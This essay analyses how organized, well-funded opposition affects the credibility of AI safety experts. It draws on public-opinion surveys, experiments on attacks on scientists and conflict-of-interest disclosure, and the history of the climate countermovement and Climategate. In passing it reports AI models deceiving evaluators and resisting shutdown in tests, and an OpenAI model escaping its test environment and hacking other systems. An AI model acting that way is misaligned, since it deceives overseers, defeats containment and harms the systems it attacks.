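# Well-funded opposition and the credibility of AI safety experts

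## Safety experts, their organized opponents, and how blame can be divided

AI safety experts are researchers, evaluators and policy specialists who warn that advanced AI could cause severe harm and who advise governments on preventing it. They work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. Since 2024, venture capital firms, AI company executives and political groups they fund have campaigned against the laws these experts propose, and sometimes against the experts personally. Governments have taken some of the experts' advice and ignored much of it. People disagree about why. The campaign may have made governments less willing to listen to the experts, the experts may have weakened their own case, or others may have sincerely disagreed with them for reasons unrelated to the campaign's money.

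Most of these experts want governments to make safety work compulsory for companies that build the most capable models, usually through tests before release, published results, outside review and some power to block dangerous systems. A smaller group wants development to stop until someone can show that it is safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) summarizes their case: models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests, the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and failures that are manageable today become intolerable once AI runs critical infrastructure or weapons.

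Opponents of strict rules generally prefer voluntary commitments, and many want preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The same report also gives their argument that AI is already widening access to legal and medical expertise and letting small firms work at a scale once reserved for large ones, and that premature rules would forfeit those gains and lose ground to China. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro contrasts an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who would constrain the pace of AI with a coalition of members of both parties who would speed up its adoption. He calls the second group "pragmatic," which strongly suggests that he prefers it.

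Organized opposition is paid, coordinated work to defeat a policy or discredit its advocates. One example is Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from AI investors and executives. Super PACs are US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A professor who thinks the fear of AI takeover is baseless, and says so, is not part of the organized opposition just for disagreeing. The safety side also has money, much of it from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

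### Standing and its three audiences

Besides the laws, the two sides are fighting over the experts' standing, meaning how far an audience believes an expert and is willing to act on the expert's advice. A spending threat can reduce that willingness without changing the belief. For example, a state senator may accept that a model could help someone build a weapon and still vote against a testing bill, because a super PAC has threatened to spend heavily against the bill's supporters. An attack on an expert's honesty reduces belief instead. Both lower the expert's standing, but experts who behave better have a much better chance of repairing the damage from attacks on their honesty than the damage from spending threats.

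An expert's reputation, and any attack on it, probably counts for more in Congress than in an agency with its own engineers. US lawmakers have little technical help of their own, and people who can't check a claim have to decide whom to trust. Congress lost its in-house technology think tank in 1995 under Newt Gingrich, according to *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for rebuilding it. Senate offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but aren't authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026).

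Officials in those agencies test models, write guidance and brief ministers, and more of them can read and judge a technical report. But they answer to politicians, so a change of government can end their willingness to act overnight, even if their beliefs stay the same.

Voters seldom deal with an expert's advice directly, but they matter because they elect lawmakers, and they seem more concerned about AI risks than lawmakers are. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most US voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. An expert can therefore have credibility with the public but little in Congress, a difference that a single figure for "the credibility of AI safety experts" would hide.

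### What surveys have measured

Nearly all measurements of trust in AI safety experts concern voters. No published survey appears to track how much members of Congress or agency officials trust these experts. Researchers have to infer that trust from votes, vetoes, appointments and invitations to testify, and a vote reflects both what a lawmaker believes and what the lawmaker fears.

The most careful measurements of public opinion come from a panel at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of US adults to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items, grouped under credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit to society. About 1,500 to 1,700 people answered in each round. The ratings of climate scientists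 date from November 2023, and the latest ratings of AI scientists and of scientists in general date from February 2025.

| Mean rating (higher is more favorable) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
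| Gap between liberals and conservatives, whole scale | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

So Americans think AI scientists are fairly competent but don't trust them much. The bottom row bears on organized opposition. AI scientists have a low average and hardly any split between left and right. Climate scientists, whom well-funded opponents have attacked for decades, have a higher average but a far wider split. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 2% for AI scientists. Adding people's media habits raised those figures to 49%, 38% and 7%. If a partisan campaign had done most of the damage to AI scientists' reputation by early 2025, we would expect their numbers to look more like those for climate scientists.

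That inference is limited because much of the campaign came after February 2025, and a campaign by companies need not split the public by party. The lead author, Dror Walter, also qualified the point in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, saying that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet."

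A bigger problem is that "AI scientists" are not AI safety experts, and many respondents probably picture the people who build the systems. Someone who believes safety experts' warnings about recklessness at AI companies should rate AI scientists poorly on unintended consequences, so the lowest score in the table could partly reflect the safety experts' success in persuading the public. Dislike of the technology may also lower the ratings. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

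The University of Wisconsin's October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults gives little evidence that public worry about AI reflects trust in the people who warn about it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found almost no partisan difference in perceived risk: 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The parties did differ in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Fear of AI was also at least as common among respondents who deferred least to science, 53% of whom rated AI as very or extremely risky, as among those who deferred most, at 48%. Respondents still wanted science to take up 57% of the policy debate, with most of the rest going to values.

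A few polls come closer to measuring whom people would believe about AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a polling firm's survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents most trusted university researchers and international bodies, and also trusted nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. That share was 29% among conservatives and 30% among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact, who are a natural audience for the experts.

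Americans tend to trust independent experts more than they trust the government or AI company leaders. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), 56% trusted independent subject matter experts to govern AI, with little difference by party, and 35% trusted the federal government. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that majorities favored independent expert testing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI company leaders. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a 2026 Pew survey in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. Outside AI, AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults were extremely or very likely to believe information that scientists had verified, compared with 19% for federal agencies and 13% for businesses.

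Much of this trust is weakly held. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above," which the researchers interpreted mostly as having no opinion. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and about 56% felt too unfamiliar with the matter to answer. An opponent or a safety expert who reaches these people early is shaping their first opinion on the subject.

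Three of the organizations behind these polls have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute advocate safety rules, and Fathom promotes new forms of AI governance. Their figures aren't necessarily wrong, but the wording of the questions matters a lot. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences negligible after 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no such stake, found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a Republican administration. Both polls measure what voters want done, not whether they believe the experts who recommend it.

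Poll questions also refer to an "independent expert" with no name, employer, donor or record of failed predictions, whereas the people opponents attack have all of these.

### Four explanations for low standing

Safety experts themselves tend to blame their loss of credibility on their opponents' resources. Well-funded opponents can buy advertisements that change what voters think of an expert, hire lobbyists who reach a lawmaker before the expert does, and spend on elections to make agreeing with the expert politically dangerous. If this is the main cause, experts' standing should fall where and when opponents run campaigns, and hold up otherwise.

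If experts' own errors are to blame, their credibility should drop after an error even when nobody is paying to publicize it, and experts who avoid such errors should keep noticeably more credibility than those who don't. These errors include overstating a finding, confidently predicting a date for a disaster that doesn't happen, backing a badly drafted bill and failing to disclose who funds them.

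Experts can disagree sincerely without anyone being paid or making a mistake. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could escape human control, and LeCun has for years dismissed the idea. A lawmaker who hears all three and sides with LeCun has not been misled by a campaign. But funders look for people who already agree with them. A group that pays to spread a skeptic's honest opinion brings it to more people without adding any dishonesty, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell how much of the resulting doubt came from the opinion itself and how much from the paid publicity.

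Future risks would be hard to prove even without organized opposition. Experts cannot show a legislature a catastrophe that has not happened, and if a precaution works, the expert who demanded it seems to have worried about nothing. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion for The Argument, a political magazine, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is consistent with this view. In focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, the case for safety rules worked with every group when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. As such incidents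 become more common, the difficulty of proving future risks should explain less of the experts' trouble persuading people, at least voters. In late September 2026, after a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

### A ceiling or a cost

Suppose opponents' resources do turn out to matter a great deal. What experts should do about it depends on the form the damage takes.

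Opposition might put a ceiling on experts' standing that they cannot exceed however well they behave, because opponents will contest them anyway. Or it might lower their standing by an amount that stronger evidence, better conduct or trusted allies can make up. Let *s* be the standing an expert would have if nobody attacked. If opposition lowers standing by a fixed amount *k*, the expert ends up with *s* − *k*, and raising *s* by ten points still raises the result by ten. If opposition sets a ceiling *C*, the expert ends up with the smaller of *s* and *C*, so raising *s* beyond *C* makes no difference. An expert who has reached the ceiling should try to weaken the opposition or reach another audience instead of further improving their evidence or conduct. Reality is probably a mixture, in which better conduct still helps under attack, but less than it would otherwise.

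### Why shares of blame need not sum to 100%

Blaming the opponents more doesn't require blaming the experts less, though people who argue about this often talk as if it does. An invented example shows why. Suppose an expert's standing with a legislature, out of 100, depends as follows on whether the expert has made errors and whether anyone has organized against the expert.

| | No organized opposition | Organized opposition |
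|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 | 52 |
| Errors | 55 | 40 |

With both errors and opposition present, the expert has lost 20 points. The expert would have lost 5 from errors alone and 8 from opposition alone, or 13 in total. The remaining 7 are a joint effect, lost only when an expert's error and an opponent's campaign coincide. This could happen because a misstatement that nobody publicizes is soon forgotten, and a campaign that can quote a real misstatement is more convincing than one that relies on insinuation.

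Without the opposition, the expert's standing would be 55 instead of 40, so the opponents account for 15 of the 20 lost points, or 75%. Without the errors, it would be 52, so the errors account for 12 points, or 60%. These shares add up to 135% because both include the 7 points that the opposition and the errors cause jointly. An expert who blames the campaign for three quarters of the damage and a critic who blames the expert for more than half of it can therefore both be right about the same case.

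The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, forces the shares to total 100% by averaging what each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Here it gives 11.5 points to opposition and 8.5 to errors. This is a convention for splitting the joint effect, and anyone deciding what to do next still needs the original figures of 15 and 12 points.

In the table, errors lower the expert's score by 5 points without an attack and by 12 points during one, so good conduct matters more under attack. A strict ceiling at 52 would reverse that. Errors alone bring the expert down to 55, which is still above the ceiling, so the bottom right cell would be 52 and carelessness would not lower the score of an expert already under attack. Whether errors hurt more or less under organized opposition is therefore worth checking in real cases.

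In the top left cell of the example, an expert with no errors and no organized opponents has 60 points rather than 100. The missing 40 points reflect sincere disagreement and the difficulty of proof, so neither better conduct nor a truce with the industry would supply them.

### Comparisons that can separate the causes

Nobody can observe the same expert in all four cells at once, but history includes pairs of cases that differ mainly in one respect.

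Comparing cases where the experts' conduct changes but their opponents stay the same gives some evidence of how conduct affects the outcome. In the invented numbers, this is the step from 40 to 52. California comes fairly close to such a comparison, since its legislature took up one AI safety bill in 2024 and a successor in 2025. To learn about the effect of opposition, we can compare cases where conduct is similar but the opponents differ, which is the step from 40 to 55. Experts with much the same message have advised governments in Washington and London, and British politics has no super PACs.

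Careful experts whom opponents attack anyway are the most useful cases for judging whether opposition puts a ceiling on experts' credibility. If they end up with roughly the same standing as careful experts whom nobody attacks, they managed to offset the damage. If their standing stays lower whatever they do, that looks like a ceiling. Among such experts, climate scientists have the longest record.

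All of these comparisons are confounded. Opponents choose whom to attack and have little reason to spend money on an expert whom lawmakers ignore, so the experts they attack will tend to be those who already had high standing. Simply comparing attacked and unattacked experts would therefore make attacks look less harmful than they are. Attacks can also change how experts behave. Some become more careful when they know that hostile readers are checking every line. Others get angry and overstate their case, and the campaign is then partly responsible for errors that look like the expert's own. Experiments avoid these problems because researchers can randomly assign which audience sees the attack.

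## Experiments on what attacks do to a scientist's credibility

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports the most relevant experiment, though it did not involve AI. Participants read short science claims, each from a named scientist, and some claims were followed by a sentence that attacked the research, the scientist or both. The researchers ran the experiment first on 439 US college students and then on 199 adults from an internet panel, who were more like the general population.

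Each person read 24 claims, twelve of which were decoys to hide the purpose of the study. Of the other twelve, six stood alone and six came with an attack, one of each kind in the table below. The researchers made up the claims or picked obscure subjects so that few readers would start with a firm opinion. In one claim, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma had found that a chemical in a foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers. Some readers learned that the study had no control group. Others learned that an ethics committee had caught Martinez fabricating data, either in this research or in an earlier paper. Others learned that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years. The remaining two attacks were on Martinez's ability. Readers learned either that Martinez had a degree from a university with very low standards or that many colleagues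 thought Martinez sloppy.

Readers rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far an attack moved the average rating toward opposition, compared with the same claim presented alone.

| What readers learned after the claim | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
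| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a poor university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues think the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

In both experiments, the top four attacks clearly lowered agreement, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The two attacks on ability had no detectable effect.

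An attack on motives can hurt a scientist's credibility as much as a real error, even when the research is unchanged. Readers who heard about the consultancy learned nothing new about the foot powder study, but they turned against its conclusion about as much as readers who heard that it had no control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more harm. Among the adults, the conflict of interest did more (−0.83 against −0.57), though with 199 people that gap could be due to chance. This is discouraging for AI safety experts, because an expert who never exaggerates can still lose a good deal of credibility if somebody draws attention to their funding.

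The readers' reaction may have been reasonable. People who can't check a study have good reason to ask who paid for it, and the conflicts of interest were true in the story they read. The experiment did not test false or exaggerated accusations, or accusations from an obviously hostile source.

The figures show no sign of the joint effect in the earlier invented example, where an error and an attack together did more damage than the sum of each alone. Fabricating the data in the study itself discredits both the scientist and the evidence, but the loss among students was only 0.70 points, compared with 1.42 if the separate losses from a flawed study and from past fabrication are added. Barnes and colleagues suggest that after one attack there may be little trust left to lose. If politics worked the same way, there would be a ceiling on the total loss, and experts already under attack for their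 motives would lose little more by also being careless.

That inference is fairly weak, though, because the researchers told readers about the flaw directly. In politics, an error often does no harm until a well-funded opponent publicizes it, and a joint effect could easily arise at that step. An experiment that skips that step can't detect the effect.

### Disclosure and the size of the payment

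Disclosing a controversial funder may not protect an expert's credibility. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 US adults. They described a research finding and asked people how far they believed it, then revealed a conflict of interest, with details varied at random, and asked how this changed their belief. In nearly every case they made clear that the author had disclosed the conflict, but trust still fell by 28% on average, and by more than 40% in two examples from the natural sciences.

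The size of the payment made only a modest difference. When the study concerned a financial trading strategy, a $10,000 consulting fee from a firm using such strategies lowered trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by 44%. Research grants lowered trust slightly less than consulting fees did, by 34% compared with 40%. Accepting only small sums from a controversial source probably does little to protect an expert's credibility.

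Control over the results mattered more. When a company supplied the data and could review the paper before release, trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey. When the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12%, but almost all of the gain came from economists. Among ordinary Americans, trust rose by 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If donors are like data providers in this respect, a written guarantee of independence might reassure specialists in an agency but do very little for voters.

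Some conflicts of interest involve no payment. In one example, an economist had written a book praising higher taxes and then published a new study of them. The public's trust fell by 19% whether the new study agreed with the book or contradicted it. Economists hardly reacted, and trusted the author slightly more when the study contradicted the book. Many AI safety experts have warned of the same danger from AI for years, so critics can say they have a similar conflict whoever funds them.

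In another example, a researcher who had donated to a political party kept more of readers' trust by reaching a conclusion that their own side wouldn't like. The study was about abortion access and women's earnings. A Republican donor who found that access made no difference lost 32% of readers' trust, while one who found a benefit lost no measurable trust.

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful because people answered in words, and Barrios and colleagues chose to count "somewhat" as a 20% change and "seriously" as 50%. Asking people how a conflict changes their belief also suggests to them that it should. Barnes and colleagues avoided that suggestion by comparing claims with and without the attack, and they also found a loss, so the direction of the effect seems solid. Neither experiment compared a disclosed conflict with one that the author had hidden and someone else exposed, and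 disclosure may well do much less damage than exposure.

### Pointing at the critic's money

An obvious response to a well-funded critic is to ask who funds them. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much that helps. It reports the same basic experiment on 105 Australian psychology students, 110 internet users from 22 nationalities and 105 Australian internet users. Each person read 16 short news items. In each item, a scientist made a claim within their own field and a second expert called it debatable.

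The researchers varied whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether the dissenter had a vested interest, such as a job at a maker of weight-loss pills or a rival theory to defend. Readers then rated the original scientist's trustworthiness from 0 to 10.

| Trust in the original scientist | Students | International sample | Australian sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter works in the field | 5.83 | 6.03 | 6.55 |
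| Dissenter works in another field | 6.54 | 6.55 | 7.05 |
| Dissenter has no vested interest | 6.05 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Dissenter has a vested interest | 6.32 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

In every sample, readers trusted the scientist at least half a point more when the critic came from another field. Revealing the critic's vested interest restored 0.27 points of trust among students, and this gain came from those who knew more science. The disclosure made no significant difference in the other two samples.

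These readers did hold a vested interest against the critic. In the Australian sample, van Antwerpen and colleagues found that average trust in the critic fell from 4.95 to 3.96 when the critic had something to gain, but the scientist under criticism did not benefit. A safety expert who answers an accusation about funding by pointing to the accuser's own funding may therefore damage the accuser's credibility without recovering much of their own. That could still be worth doing before a vote, because a lawmaker choosing between two advisers cares which is more believable.

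Every version of the experiment included a dissenter, so nobody can tell how much the objection reduced trust or what share of that lost trust the students restored. The cue was also subtle, often just the name of an employer, and some readers missed it. A campaign that spelled out the connection might work better. Even so, the pattern suggests that a critic with real expertise in AI damages a safety expert's credibility much more than a hired spokesperson does, and that exposing the expert critic's funding won't restore most of the lost trust.

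### Replies and advance warnings

The scientists in the experiments above could not reply to the attacks, but real experts usually can. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports three experiments on public discussions between an opponent of vaccination and an advocate. The opponent did damage in every experiment. A good rebuttal from the advocate reduced the damage, as an earlier study had also found, but advocates don't always get the chance to reply, or reply well. Warning the audience beforehand also helped, including with trust in institutions and intention to get vaccinated. Having advocates outnumber the opponent made no detectable difference. Long lists of signatures may therefore do little for open letters, though a letter differs from a debate.

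A psychological inoculation warns people that somebody may try to mislead them and refutes the false claim before they meet it, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled many inoculation experiments. On average, inoculation made misinformation less believable by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect, and true information more believable by 0.20. Results varied a lot between experiments. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) tested six kinds of inoculation on 6,816 people, including one about trust in scientists, and found almost no protection.

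Inoculation is also limited because it works by refuting false claims. If an expert really does take a donor's money, there is nothing to refute. The expert can disclose the funding first and explain what the donor does and doesn't control, but Barrios and colleagues found that disclosed conflicts still reduce trust.

Opponents can use advance warnings too. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a study in which people who already suspected the US government's motives for invading Iraq were less likely to believe false reports about the war after those reports were retracted. Presumably, a lawmaker who hears early on that safety experts have a hidden agenda would resist their warnings in much the same way, even if the warnings were true.

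### Politicians and their staff

Politicians often deal with interested parties and might be better than the public at discounting what they say. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz surveyed about 300 Chilean elected officials in 2022. The officials did trust interested parties less, rating academics 5.9 on a seven-point scale, a government environmental agency 5.2 and an association of private banks 3.6. Cruz then asked them to judge policy proposals from short briefs, and randomly varied the source of the criticism in each brief.

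The source of the criticism made no significant difference to the politicians' judgments. A housing proposal scored 5.5 out of 10 when the criticism came from an academic and 5.4 when it came from a housing association that Cruz had invented. With so few politicians, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A nuclear energy proposal, for instance, scored half a point lower when the trusted agency criticized it than when an environmental group did.

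If this result holds up, an attack on an expert's credibility may reduce trust in the expert more than it reduces the expert's influence over politicians, because much of that influence comes from the argument itself. The same would apply to industry lobbyists, whom politicians distrust but apparently listen to anyway.

US officials also respond to evidence. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) tested this on local and state policymakers and found that they could update their positions in response to experts, across party lines. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues) reproduced the results almost perfectly.

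But the quality of the evidence may count for less than experts would like. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) asked 1,713 US local government workers to choose between hypothetical programs whose summaries varied at random on 15 features. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. Testing a program in a randomized experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Favorable political conditions, such as a supportive council, added 8.9 points over unfavorable ones.

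Very few of Spohn and colleagues' respondents held elected office, and over 70% were Democrats, so they don't represent Congress well. Still, if officials who handle AI policy think similarly, opponents have little to gain from attacking a safety expert's methods and more from making the expert's proposal politically awkward, a problem that better research won't fix.

An expert's perceived political side also matters in Congress. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 436 congressional staffers, who were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. The effect was particularly strong among committed partisans. The experiment did not test attacks on the think tanks, but it suggests that opponents could do real harm by persuading one party's staff that AI safety experts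 belong to the other side.

### How far the results apply to AI policy

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how attacks on AI safety experts' honesty, funding or competence affect their credibility. The case for expecting similar losses of credibility therefore rests on experiments about foot powder and weight-loss pills.

The attacks that Barnes and colleagues tested were single sentences about strangers, and readers answered immediately afterwards. A political campaign repeats its message for months, which could add to the damage or could make people stop caring about the accusation. We can't tell which from these experiments. Familiarity with the expert probably limits the damage. Barrios and colleagues found that people who believed a finding more firmly at the start lost less trust when they learned of a conflict of interest. An accusation should therefore hurt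 a little-known policy analyst more than a famous scientist or an adviser whom a legislator has relied on for years.

The experiments' use of neutral topics is less of a problem for AI than it would be for climate change, because Walter and colleagues found little partisan division over AI scientists. People without a partisan view of a subject are more like the readers in these experiments, who had no reason to defend or reject the scientist in advance. If AI becomes a partisan issue, the results will apply to it less well.

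The kind of conflict also differs. Martinez took money from a company that would profit from the finding, whereas accusations against AI safety experts mostly concern philanthropic donors who share their worries. Those ties are more like the research grants and ideological commitments that Barrios and colleagues tested. Ideological conflicts lowered trust by 17% on average, about half as much as the grants did, so the loss may be smaller than the foot powder result implies, though probably not zero.

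Some experiments concern AI, but none test attacks on the messenger. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2021 that sent randomly assigned emails about AI to all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Stories, such as one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, raised engagement by 30% compared with an email that only introduced the organization. Neutral expert information did no better than the stories. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which takes much less commitment than voting for a bill. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read about an AI risk in a social media post from scientists, the government, an AI company or one of three other sources.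 The experiment can compare messengers, but it can't show how an accusation would change their credibility.

Hearing AI risk disputed doesn't necessarily stop people from being persuaded of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a conversation between two sides. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. This is weak evidence because the audience had chosen to come and there was no control group. A debate about the risk is also much gentler than a campaign against the people who warn of it.

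Focus groups run by Engagious in the summer of 2026 suggest that experts can depend less on their own credibility by citing documented incidents. In the first round, the firm supported the case for worrying about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model's escape, which most participants had never heard of. Risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real to conservatives as well. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not assign people at random, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. But an argument based on a documented event requires less trust in the person making it, so attacks on that person's motives should weaken it less.

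## Climate scientists: a funded countermovement and the 2009 email scandal

Laboratory experiments can show that an accusation lowers trust in a stranger, but they can't show how decades of organized opposition affect trust in a whole profession. Climate science is the closest real case. Its opponents have had steady funding since at least the early 1990s, and pollsters measured the public's reaction to the scientists' own email scandal within weeks of it breaking in 2009.

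### Who paid, and for what

Sociologists use the name "climate change countermovement" for the network of companies, donors, think tanks and advocacy groups that works to block or delay action on climate change. An overview from the American Sociological Association dates the corporate part to the early 1990s, when fossil fuel companies such as ExxonMobil began efforts that included funding misinformation campaigns. According to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*, conservative think tanks mainly argued that acting on climate change would cost too much and that climate science was doubtful.

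The best-known estimate of the money comes from a 2014 study by the sociologist Robert Brulle, who put the groups' combined income at just above $900 million a year. This figure covers everything the groups received, though people often misread it as the amount spent on fighting climate policy. Brulle counted all their income because organizations such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute also work on many other subjects, nonprofit tax returns don't divide income by topic, and most grant records don't state a meaningful purpose.

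In *Obstructing action*, Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how much 128 countermovement organizations spent on climate. They collected about 615,000 documents from the organizations' websites and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, to find what fraction of each group's output was mainly about climate or energy. They then multiplied that fraction by the group's spending for the year.

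| 2003 to 2018 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Average yearly contributions to the 128 groups, all purposes | $616 million |
| Estimated yearly spending on climate and energy | $36 million |
| Highest yearly spending on climate and energy (2012) | $57 million |

The $36 million figure is rough, since a web page can cost almost nothing and a television campaign a great deal. It also leaves out trade associations and companies' direct spending on lobbying and advertising, so the whole campaign cost more. But the nonprofit part of the countermovement probably cost much less than the $900 million figure suggests.

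The countermovement's funding was also steady and concentrated. The top 10% of foundations gave 94% of the grant money, and the largest givers included the Scaife, Bradley and Koch family foundations. Brulle and colleagues argue that conservative donors built institutions with a consistent message over many years, whereas progressive foundations tended to pay for separate short-term projects.

The researchers couldn't identify the sources of 74% of all contributions, though some of that money may be small donations from ordinary supporters. Two of the largest grant makers, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, exist partly to keep their contributors anonymous. In 2016 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse held up a book, *Why Scientists Disagree About Climate Change*, which the Heartland Institute, a think tank, had mailed to thousands of schoolteachers, and asked who had paid for it. Five years later,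 Brulle and colleagues still couldn't identify who had funded the book.

The number of countries with at least one organized group opposing climate policy has more than doubled in 35 years, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability. These groups usually form after a government has built environmental protection into its institutions. Organized opposition is therefore partly a sign that experts already have some influence, which is one reason to be careful when comparing attacked experts with ignored ones.

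### The emails

In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in Britain and posted online more than a thousand emails and other documents from its Climatic Research Unit. Critics picked out a few and said they showed scientists exaggerating warming, suppressing research they disagreed with and conspiring to delete messages that people had requested under freedom of information law. The affair became known as Climategate.

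In the most famous email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote to Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University about a "trick" to "hide the decline." The decline was in some tree-ring records, which scientists use to estimate past temperatures. Thermometers showed warming over the same decades, but the email sounded like a confession that temperatures were falling. Jones and Mann said critics had taken the words out of context.

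Several later investigations found no fraud or scientific misconduct, according to *The legacy of climategate* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2012). Pennsylvania State University cleared Mann on all four charges it considered. A review for the University of East Anglia, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, cleared Jones and his colleagues of dishonesty but criticized their lack of openness. So the scientists had made an error, but a much less serious one than their opponents alleged.

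By the time the inquiries reported, Senator James Inhofe had called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Jones had stepped down temporarily, received death threats and considered suicide.

A clearer scientific mistake came to light soon afterwards. The latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had given a wrong date, 2035, for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* describes a June 2010 survey in which about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, whose emails turned out to contain no fraud, while only a quarter remembered hearing of mistakes in the IPCC report. Most of them could recall no details of either.

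### Who lost trust

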